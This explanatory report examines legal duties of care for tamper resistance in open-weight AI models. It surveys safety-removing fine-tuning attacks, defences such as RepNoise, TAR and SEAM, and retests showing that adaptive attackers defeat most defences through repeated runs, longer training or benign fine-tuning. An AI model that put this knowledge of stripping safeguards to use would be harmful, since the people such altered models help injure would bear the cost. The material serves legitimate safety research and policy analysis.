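# Legal standards of care for tamper resistance in open-weight AI models

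## What is tamper resistance, and why would the law ask for it?

Tamper resistance is the degree to which an AI model's safeguards survive when someone alters the model. It matters mainly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can run and change a copy. A safeguard is anything the developer builds in before release to stop the model from helping with harm, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests or a deliberate gap in its knowledge of a dangerous subject. Tampering means weakening those safeguards by changing the weights or the internal signals the model computes as it runs. A safeguard that withstands an hour of one kind of tampering may fail after a day of it, or after an hour of another kind, so the label "tamper-resistant" means little without a description of the attacks tested.

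People hurt with the help of an altered model may never find the person who altered it, and that person may have no money. The developer is easy to find, so lawyers have a practical reason to ask whether it owed the injured people a model that was harder to alter. The answer depends partly on what engineers can currently build.

### Weights, copies and control

The weights of a language model are numbers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion of them. When a user types a question, the software converts the text to numbers and runs them through many multiplications and additions with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 story from the US broadcaster NPR, compares the weights to knobs and dials in a machine. The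 weights are set automatically during training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a program shows the model trillions of fragments of text and adjusts the weights each time to make the next prediction slightly better. Shorter rounds of training then teach the model to hold a conversation and to decline some requests.

The same set of numbers stores everything the model has learned, including its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse to discuss nerve agents. Anyone who has the file can continue training the model on a small set of their own examples. This is called fine-tuning, and much of it is harmless. For example, a hospital might want better summaries of its notes, or a company might want its product names spelled correctly.

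With a hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, the weights never leave the company's control. The company can filter what users send and what the model returns, watch for misuse, close accounts, or withdraw the model. Hosted models still fail, and WXXI News notes that users have talked popular chatbots out of their refusals with cleverly phrased prompts, but the company can repair a weakness after somebody reports it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study from the British government body that tests advanced models, states that a developer who releases weights loses these options permanently.

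Two OpenAI releases show how publishing a model's weights limits what its developer can fix later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Taking down the download page would slow the spread but would not affect the copies already on other people's machines. A developer can also ship content filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial for a user to disable. After release, the developer can influence those copies only through what it built into the weights beforehand, which is why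 debates about open weights keep returning to tamper resistance.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that proposed AI rules too often assume a single company develops a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens downstream. Such a rule may require things a publisher of weights cannot do.

Irreversibility also has benefits. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the benefits of open weights include being able to run a model privately, without sending data to the provider, and to rely on a version that nobody will change or discontinue. Researchers also need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of the institute's own. Slater reports that in the summer of 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open weights and asking for targeted measures against genuine risks instead of sweeping restrictions.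 Any legal duty of tamper resistance would have to leave room for these uses, because laboratories study models through the same access that criminals use to retrain them.

### Two things a tamperer may want

People most often tamper with a model to remove its refusals. The model already has the knowledge, but the developer has fine-tuned it not to share it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A little further training can restore the hidden capability. If this is right, a trained refusal is weak protection against anyone who has the weights, even if the model refuses firmly in conversation.

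The other aim is to give the model a dangerous skill it lacks, or to restore one the developer tried to remove. This is usually harder, because the attacker must find suitable data and train on it for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that the British government commissioned, lists fine-tuning a model for harmful applications separately from undoing its safety training. Image generators are the clearest real example. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

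The distinction will matter in court. If a tamperer only removes a model's refusals, the dangerous knowledge came from the developer, but if the tamperer had to teach the model that knowledge, the developer supplied only a general-purpose tool. A safeguard may also work well against one kind of tampering and badly against the other, so a law that required only "resistance to tampering" would leave unclear which kind it meant.

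Some tampering involves no bad intent. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released. The hospital that wanted better summaries may weaken its model's refusals without knowing it.

### How common it is

Until recently, removing a model's safeguards took some expertise. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company, tested how hard it is now, and The Irish Times published the results in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using freely available software and ordinary hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had declined. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and produced code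 for stealing credit card details.

The maker of the software told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its publication. These figures come from him, and he has an interest in reporting large ones. The download count also doesn't show how many people used the models or whether anyone used them to commit a crime.

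NPR's count uses a different source and supports the same conclusion. Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one particular technique, compared with about 600 in 2024. The count leaves out models altered in other ways, though a research consortium funded by the US Department of Homeland Security found that those are now the smaller group on the site. The two counts probably overlap, so they cannot be added together.

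Fewer figures exist on what people do with the altered copies, because the models run on private machines that the developer can't monitor. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days examining open models that their operators had left reachable from the internet. Among thousands of installations, they found hundreds where someone had removed the safeguards. They could read the operator's standing instructions to the model in about a quarter of cases, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harmful activity. The survey does not cover people who keep their machines off the public internet, as a careful criminal would.

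Models without refusals also have legitimate uses. Alice's chief executive told NPR that they help with cybersecurity research, and a terrorism researcher said that police may use them to simulate attacks. So the evidence shows that removing refusals is cheap, quick and popular, but not how much harm has followed, or how much of that harm people would have done anyway with other models or a search engine. Regulators use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds beyond what other available models and sources already make possible.

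### A lead of a few months

How much a removed safeguard matters depends on what the model can do. Legislators could wait for better defences if open-weight models were years behind the best hosted ones, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in a May 2026 study that the gap averaged four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available, scored on an index that combines many benchmarks, and counted back to the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. The gap is six months under a stricter test that requires the open model to score higher than the older leader.

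Epoch thinks both numbers may be too small, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and companies with closed models do not always release their best. The gap is not shrinking on this measure, since Epoch's previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Mozilla estimated the gap at just over four months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. It is somewhat reassuring to have an estimate from a long-standing advocate of open software, because the big American laboratories may benefit from warning about open weights, even if their warnings are sincere. The same article quotes a competition campaigner who points out that these laboratories sell products which cheap open models threaten.

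The estimated lag between open and closed models is a little longer for hacking skills, where misuse is an immediate worry. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. Closed models can still improve a lot in a few months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the strongest open model on cyber tasks at its release.

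The British institute treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, which seems right. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had recorded. If that lag holds, open models would reach the same level between August and November 2026, though the institute warns that its results do not predict whether they will.

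### What the law could demand

In common-law countries, the usual way to get compensation for harm is to sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. Suppose somebody downloads a model, trains it to stop refusing harmful requests, and uses it to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital's computers. If a patient dies as a result and the family sues the developer for negligence, they have to prove four things.

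- **Duty.** The developer owed care to people like the patient, a stranger with whom it had no dealings.
- **Breach.** The developer fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution the law expects from someone whose conduct may injure others.
- **Causation.** The patient would have lived had the developer taken proper care, and the criminal's own deliberate act does not break the link.
- **Damage.** The family suffered a loss of a kind the law compensates. A death plainly counts, while purely financial losses are harder to recover in many places.

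If safeguards are weak, the developer can argue against breach that no better precaution existed, and against causation that a better one would have delayed the criminal by only an afternoon. The phrase "duty of care" is already used in the policy debate. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance told Reuters that laboratories are not responsible for every downstream misuse but keep a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms, document risks and provide tools for mitigation. That is a view about where responsibility ought to lie, and a court would still have to work through the four elements of negligence.

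Negligence law applies after someone has been injured. A legislature can instead require tests, documents or particular safeguards before release, and a regulator can enforce those rules before anyone is hurt. The case for acting before release is that a judgment five years later cannot recall copies already released, and damages for a very large disaster might exceed what any developer could pay. The case against is that rule-makers must decide in advance what developers have to do, in a field where this year's defence may fail next year, whereas a court can examine a single release after the facts are known. The two approaches also interact, because courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence.

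Either kind of law must also specify whether it imposes a best-efforts duty or a duty of result. A best-efforts duty, which lawyers also call an obligation of means, requires a person to try properly and judges them by their conduct. A surgeon, for example, normally owes a patient competent treatment but not a cure. A person breaches a duty of result whenever they fail to achieve the outcome, however hard they tried, as when a carrier loses a parcel it promised to deliver.

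Under the second kind of rule, a developer may not release a model whose safeguards a user can remove. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can at best make removal sufficiently onerous. If they are right, every open-weight release would break the rule, and the legislature would have banned open weights without saying so. It could soften the rule by setting an attack budget, the amount of training, data or money that a safeguard must withstand, but somebody would have to choose that amount. A best-efforts duty avoids the ban, but it has no content until someone decides which efforts are worth making.

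The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* judges that no current solution gives hard guarantees of safety, but that several can meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination. A developer's lawyer would cite the lack of guarantees to argue that it is not unreasonable to leave out a precaution that fails. The family's lawyer could cite it too, to argue that a developer who knew no safeguard would hold should not have released the weights. A court could find the same release blameless or indefensible, depending on what it takes "reasonable" to mean when none of the available methods reliably works.

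## How do defences against safety-removing fine-tuning work?

To decide whether a developer should have used a better safeguard, a court must understand what the better safeguards do. Most are designed around the attacker's goal. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) defines that goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. Someone who wants help making a poison gains nothing from a model that has stopped refusing but writes nonsense. A developer can therefore defend a model by denying the attacker either the compliance or the ability.

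The same authors used this distinction to sort fifteen published defences. In twelve, the developer tries to make harmful training ineffective, which they call anchoring. In the other three, harmful training succeeds but wrecks the model's general ability, which they call self-destruction. Some methods do a little of both. Against either kind, the attacker already has the finished model when choosing the data, the training method and the number of training steps.

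### What a training step does

In each training step, a program takes a piece of text and checks what probability the model gave to each fragment, given the text before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. It is zero if the model gave every correct fragment a probability of 100%, about 0.7 if it gave them 50%, and about 4.6 if it gave them 1%. The program then calculates the gradient, a list showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

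The harmful loss, $L_h$, is the model's average loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The capability loss, $L_c$, is its average loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker trains the model to lower $L_h$ and needs $L_c$ to stay low. With ordinary refusal training, $L_h$ falls after a few steps because the knowledge is already in the weights. Anchoring should keep $L_h$ high, while self-destruction may let $L_h$ fall but should make $L_c$ rise with it.

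### Four formulas for a future attacker

To build a defence, the developer writes a formula for a "defence loss", $L_{\text{def}}$, and trains the model to minimise it. Zloczower and colleagues found that the fifteen formulas are variations on four templates. All four contain the term $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = L_s(\theta) + L_c(\theta)$, where $\theta$ (theta) stands for all the model's weights, $L_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and $L_c$ is low when the model remains useful. Without $L_c$, training could produce a model that is very safe but unusable.

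In the template called the *robust-alignment basin*, the developer trains the model to behave well even after someone nudges its weights:

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a nudge to the model's weights, $\Delta$ is the set of nudges the developer prepares for, and "max" selects the most damaging one. $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much extra emphasis ordinary ability receives. Some methods instead nudge the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Vaccine, for example, trains refusals while disturbing the activations. The developer assumes that the attacker will stay within $\Delta$, but an attacker who keeps training can change the weights in ways that $\Delta$ doesn't include.

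*Harmful-information removal* targets what the model knows:

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h)$$

$D_h$ is a set of harmful requests with answers that comply. Because of the minus sign, minimising the formula raises the harmful loss. $R_{\text{purge}}$ is a penalty that stays large while the activations for $D_h$ contain usable information, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two terms. This approach assumes that an attacker needs the internal features the developer has scrambled, but more training may build new ones.

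In a *look-ahead defence*, the developer plays the attacker:

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

SimAttack fine-tunes the model on $D_h$ for some number of steps and returns the altered weights, $\theta'$. The penalty $R$ is large if the altered model has a property the developer wants to prevent. The result is anchoring if $R$ penalises compliance with harmful requests, and self-destruction if it penalises continued good performance on ordinary tasks. CTRAP, a self-destruction method, simulates one harmful step and trains the model so that, after such a step, it would answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. Look-ahead methods depend on the real attack resembling the simulated one, including in length.

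The simulated attack goes back to MLAC, a method from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson and colleagues, 2023). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes MLAC as a way to prevent BERT-style models, an older design that does not write text one fragment after another, from learning harmful tasks. Zloczower and colleagues class MLAC as anchoring, despite the title of Henderson's paper, because it keeps the harmful loss high along the simulated attack and does not aim to destroy general ability.

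The remaining template, the *coupling trap*, has no simulated attacker:

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$$

$D_c$ contains ordinary tasks, and $L_{\text{couple}}$ is low when improving on the harmful examples makes the model worse at those tasks. A simple version, SDD, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. An attacker who trains that habit away should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. The developer assumes that this link between learning harmful behaviour and losing ordinary ability will survive the attack, but the attacker's training can change any of the weights, including those that create the link.

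| Template | Anchoring | Self-destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-alignment basin | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | |
| Harmful-information removal | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) | |
| Look-ahead defence | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, KT-IPA (in part) | CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | | SEAM, SDD |

The boundaries between the templates are a little loose. For instance, Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under the basin in their table but describe it in their text as a look-ahead method. More importantly, they find that every template relies on a limited picture of the attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public.

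### Representation noising

RepNoise (representation noising) targets the knowledge a model withholds when it refuses. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues designed it in *Representation Noising* (2024) for developers who have no control over a model once an attacker has its weights.

A language model processes text in many layers, and the activations at each layer represent the text in a form the next layer can use. Two passages about the same poison will normally produce related activations, so an attacker who trains on one of them also improves the model's answers about the other. RepNoise should break that relationship. The procedure runs as follows:

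1. The developer collects harmful requests with compliant answers, and a separate set of harmless examples.
2. A program runs the harmful texts through the model and records the activations at each layer.
3. It draws random numbers from a bell curve and measures how far the recorded activations, taken together, differ from them. The measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, is close to zero when the two collections look alike.
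4. It adjusts the weights to shrink that difference.

According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, the program also trains the model to get worse at predicting the harmful answers while keeping its performance on harmless tasks. The training goes layer by layer, because harmful information left intact in one layer could help an attacker recover the rest.

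The attacker's gradient normally strengthens features that already help the model produce a harmful answer. If the defence works, the gradient has little to strengthen, because noise contains no such features. However, Rosati and colleagues claim protection only against "in-distribution" attacks, in which the attacker's examples resemble the ones the developer used in step 1. This is a serious limitation because the developer can't choose the attacker's examples.

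### Simulating the attacker

TAR ("tampering attack resistance") is the best-known look-ahead defence. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed it, argue that developers may fall short of reasonable care under existing tort law if criminals can easily customise their models.

The method starts with an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. To restrict knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking, it uses a safeguard related to RepNoise, which assigns each fragment of hazardous text its own random direction and trains the model's activations for that fragment to point in that direction. This hides the knowledge from a normal user, but a short fine-tuning run would bring it back.

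The second phase has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a program copies the current model and attacks the copy with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning. In the outer loop, it measures how far the attack got and corrects the original model, so that the same attack would achieve less next time. Then it attacks the corrected model. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights. Each correction follows this rule:

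$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta\,(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, g_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model before the correction, $\theta_i$ is the model after it, and $\eta$ (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. The gradient $g_{\text{TR}}$ is used to make the attacked copy less useful to the attacker, and $g_{\text{retain}}$ is used to preserve ordinary ability, partly by keeping the activations for harmless text close to what they were. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these terms. For biology, the resistance term counted four times as much as the retention term.

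Computing $g_{\text{TR}}$ exactly would require working out how a small change to the starting weights affects each of the 64 attack steps, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. The program instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. To save more computation, it also checks the copy at several points during one attack, for example every fourth step, so that a single run covers attacks of many lengths.

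The defence's success depends heavily on what the developer measures in the outer loop. Earlier work tried to raise the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few simulated steps, but the loss at later steps stayed low, so an attacker would only have had to keep training. They switched to maximising entropy, which is highest when the model assigns equal probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the attacker then made no progress at any point in the simulated run. For refusals they used a different measure, which checks whether the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

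The inner loop can include several kinds of attack, and the choice of attacks also affects how well the defence works. Early versions of TAR failed against one two-stage attack, but TAR resisted it much better once the simulations included a 64-step version of it. This helps a developer who knows which attack to expect.

### From step 50 to step 500

An example with invented numbers shows the limits of training against a simulated attack. Suppose a developer simulates 50 steps of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to keep the harmful loss at 8 throughout. Suppose also that the model becomes useful to a criminal once the loss falls below 2.

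The training could produce either of two models. In model A, the loss stays at 8 however long the attack continues. In model B, it stays at 8 until step 50 and then falls by 0.015 per step. At step 100, model B's loss is 7.25 and the defence still looks good. The loss falls below 2 just after step 450 and reaches 1.25 by step 500.

The developer's formula gives A and B the same score because it includes no measurement after step 50, so training does not favour A. A test of 50 or even 100 steps would not reveal the problem either. The developer may have produced A by luck, but only a longer attack can show that.

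Protection often extends some way past the simulation. TAR simulated 64 steps, and the attacker's loss held a steady plateau for about 500 steps, though by 1,000 steps the result varied with the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues also compared simulations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and found that longer ones produced longer plateaus. However, a developer can't determine from the length of the simulation alone where the protection ends.

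*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to simulate longer attacks. It considers a developer who simulates $T_{\text{train}}$ steps when the real attack will take $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, and derives a limit on $\sigma$ (sigma), the relative error in the gradient the developer uses for corrections:

$$\sigma \leq \eta\,\big(M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

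Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how abruptly the gradients of the harmful loss and the safe loss can change, $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one, and $O(\eta^2)$ covers terms that become negligible when the learning rate is small. The second term in the large brackets depends on the gap between the number of steps in the real attack and in the simulation. For a 500-step attack, the gap is 450 with a 50-step simulation and 200 with a 300-step simulation. Even if the gap were zero, the first term would remain, and it grows with the length of the real attack whatever the developer does. The result also assumes that the attacker uses the developer's own data and learning rate, so it describes a favourable case.

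The paper's own defence, PATCHER, reduces the computation needed for long simulations by reusing each one. It simulates an attack of 300 steps, records the total shift in the weights, and uses that shift for 1,000 corrections before simulating another attack. Over 15 rounds this takes 4,500 simulated steps, whereas a fresh attack for each correction would take 4.5 million. Simulations of 50 steps gave no robust defence against a real attack of 2,000 steps. Protection improved quickly as the simulations grew to 300 steps, and more slowly after that.

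A developer could always simulate for longer, but the attacker can also train for longer, and the attacker chooses second.

### Making the attack ruin the model

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced SEAM, the clearest example of a coupling trap. It is meant to make every step towards harmful behaviour also reduce the model's general competence.

The program calculates one gradient from harmful examples, $g_h$, and another from ordinary tasks, $g_c$. It then trains the model so that the two point in opposite directions. When an attacker takes a step to lower the harmful loss, the capability loss changes by approximately

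$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\, g_h \cdot g_c$$

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. If the gradients point in opposing directions, that sum is negative and the capability loss rises. For example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a sum of −4, each harmful step adds 0.04 to $L_c$. If the sum stayed at −4, 100 steps would raise the loss by 4 and probably make the model useless.

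After five steps, though, it would have risen by only 0.2, which an attacker who needs only a few steps might accept. SEAM's second component therefore trains the model away from harmful answers in advance, so that the attacker needs more steps to recover them and damages the model more in the process. A third component trains the model to refuse harmful requests and helps keep its internal handling of them stable.

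To change the direction of a gradient, the program must calculate how the gradient varies with each weight. A full table of these values has one row and one column for every weight, so a model with eight billion weights would need 64 quintillion entries. SEAM uses an approximation that avoids building the table, which makes the method practical for large models.

Self-destruction raises a fairness problem that a court or regulator would have to consider, because an honest user can trigger it by accident. TAR has a similar side effect, even though it is an anchoring method. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR stopped an attack from recovering hazardous knowledge, the model's general ability was also low afterwards. They consider this acceptable because preserving that ability is the attacker's responsibility. But they acknowledge that ordinary users would have to keep restricted material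 out of their own training data or end up with a poor model. A hospital's infectious-disease notes might well contain such material. Fine-tuning two TAR models on economics texts raised their scores on economics questions by about four to five percentage points and recovered little hazardous knowledge, so users in unrelated fields should be safer.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model doesn't learn from it. An attacker who removes the refusals from such a model still has to train it in the dangerous skills from scratch.

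The timing matters because, as Casper and colleagues explain, models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and developers find it hard to remove later. A filter has to sort through trillions of fragments of text, so developers usually work in stages, with a quick test that passes the clearly harmless documents and a slower one that examines the rest. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data this way with less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though their filter also removed many harmless documents.

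The main drawback of filtering pretraining data is that a developer has to decide to do it before training begins. RepNoise, TAR and SEAM work on a finished model, so a developer can add them shortly before release. A developer may not discover a mistake in the filter until the end of a long training run, and correcting it may mean starting again. Anyone who builds on another company's open-weight model cannot filter its pretraining data. A legal duty to filter would therefore have to fall on whoever does the pretraining, and apply before it begins.

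The results of filtering training data have so far depended on the subject. Casper and colleagues report that filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. However, one filter applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why. Filtering an entire scientific field seems to work better than filtering a niche topic. Filtering does little to make tendencies such as refusing or using toxic language more durable, probably because a model can learn a new behaviour from a few examples but needs many to learn a body of technical knowledge.

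Filtering training data suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is fairly easy to separate from the rest. A model trained without detailed virology texts can still write software, translate contracts and summarise most medical notes. It would be less useful to vaccine researchers, but most users would not notice the difference.

Harmful cyber security knowledge is much harder to separate from useful knowledge. To repair a program that crashes when someone enters too much text, a programmer has to understand how the extra text overwrites the computer's memory. An attacker needs the same understanding to take control of the machine. This knowledge is spread through programming manuals, bug reports and ordinary code, and a filter strict enough to remove it would leave the model poor at programming. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit skills so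 closely tied to useful ones. Hacking is also the most immediate concern with current open-weight models, so a rule that relied on filtering alone would miss much of the risk.

Even in biology, it is easier to give a model missing knowledge in its prompt than to train the model on it. Casper and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could answer questions about biological threats effectively when given a relevant text, such as a textbook or scientific paper, with each question. Many models can now search the web for such texts themselves. A model that lacks the knowledge may be worse at finding the right text, as a layperson is, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Some techniques for removing knowledge after training did stop a model from using supplied texts, but only until someone tampered with the model.

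## How well do the defences hold when the attacker adapts?

Developers usually test a defence against the attack they had in mind when they built it. An adaptive attacker chooses an attack after seeing the defence, and anyone who downloads the weights can attempt this. Most of the published defences that outsiders have retested have failed, sometimes after a very small change to the attack. Filtering the pretraining data has produced the best results so far, but the main evidence for it comes from the team that built the filter.

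### Rerunning the original tests

In 2024 two defences, RepNoise and TAR, looked especially promising. A model with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after its developers fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks, some up to 5,000 steps long, and described it as the first method to prove robust under the testing they considered.

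For *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) downloaded the defended models and repeated the attacks, at first changing only the order of the attacker's training examples. RepNoise's original test code used the same order every time, so it always produced the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, using a different random order each time. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the same model without a defence.

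TAR had the same weakness. Qi and colleagues measured it with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The TAR model scored about that before any attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two 1,000-step attacks did not raise the score and that a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the score of the original model. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so nothing suggests they were misreported, but a real attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

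Other small changes had similar effects. The attacks on both defences became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library. A minor change to the training schedule did the same for the attack on TAR. Fine-tuning TAR on text that its developers had set aside as harmless also brought back most of the restricted knowledge, so an honest user might restore it by accident. Putting the questions in the model's usual chat format raised the score of the first released version of TAR above 45% with no tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues later released a second version without that flaw.

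Qi and colleagues used only the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed their defences could resist, which makes the results more damaging. But they tested only two defences, and they acknowledge that such methods may still make some attacks harder.

### One test for 21 models

Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that a defence resists thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while independent testers can confirm only several hundred. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite this gap in *TamperBench* as a reason for a common test, because developers have so far chosen their own attacks and measures of success.

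The main test covers 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, and nine kinds of tampering. Some fine-tune the model on harmless data, others fine-tune it on harmful answers, and one disturbs its internal signals while it runs. For each model and kind of tampering, a program tries 40 combinations of settings. It keeps the most harmful result, provided that the model has lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam in academic subjects. Without this condition, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

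StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scores a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Each worst-case score is the highest of up to 360 results, which may inflate it slightly, but an attacker can also pick the best of many attempts.

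Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, released by the defences' developers. One defence, CRL, retrains the model's internal handling of harmful requests, but the CRL model's worst-case score was 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model had lost more than half of its exam score before any attack. CRL did somewhat better when the fine-tuning data was harmless, with an average score of 0.26 against 0.35. That could help the hospital that only wants better summaries of its notes.

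Blocking only the most effective attack would help a developer little, because an attacker could switch to another. Hossain and colleagues found that the various kinds of harmful fine-tuning produced similar average scores, between 0.76 and 0.84.

Seven defences were built from scratch into each of three eight-billion-parameter models. On two of the models, four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR reduced the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

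Because the inventors' default settings may not suit every model, Hossain and colleagues also tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning helped against this attack. Booster reduced the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The TAR variant reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But under full-strength fine-tuning, all these models scored at least 0.82, whether or not the defence had been tuned. Booster may therefore protect a user whose training data contains a few harmful examples, but it does very little against a deliberate attacker.

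An attacker may not need to train the model at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that well-known methods requiring few resources and no fine-tuning also defeated defended models.

### Letting the same attack run

Hossain and colleagues gave the attacker many options, whereas Zloczower and colleagues let the attacker only continue fine-tuning. They applied each of six defences to four models with seven or eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers for three passes, or 3,375 steps. Repeating this at three learning rates gave 72 runs on defended models, and they measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run.

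In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release. Its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases from 0.022 to 0.520. The defences made little difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

The attack did not always make the model worse at ordinary questions. The harmfulness of Llama-2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while its score on ordinary questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

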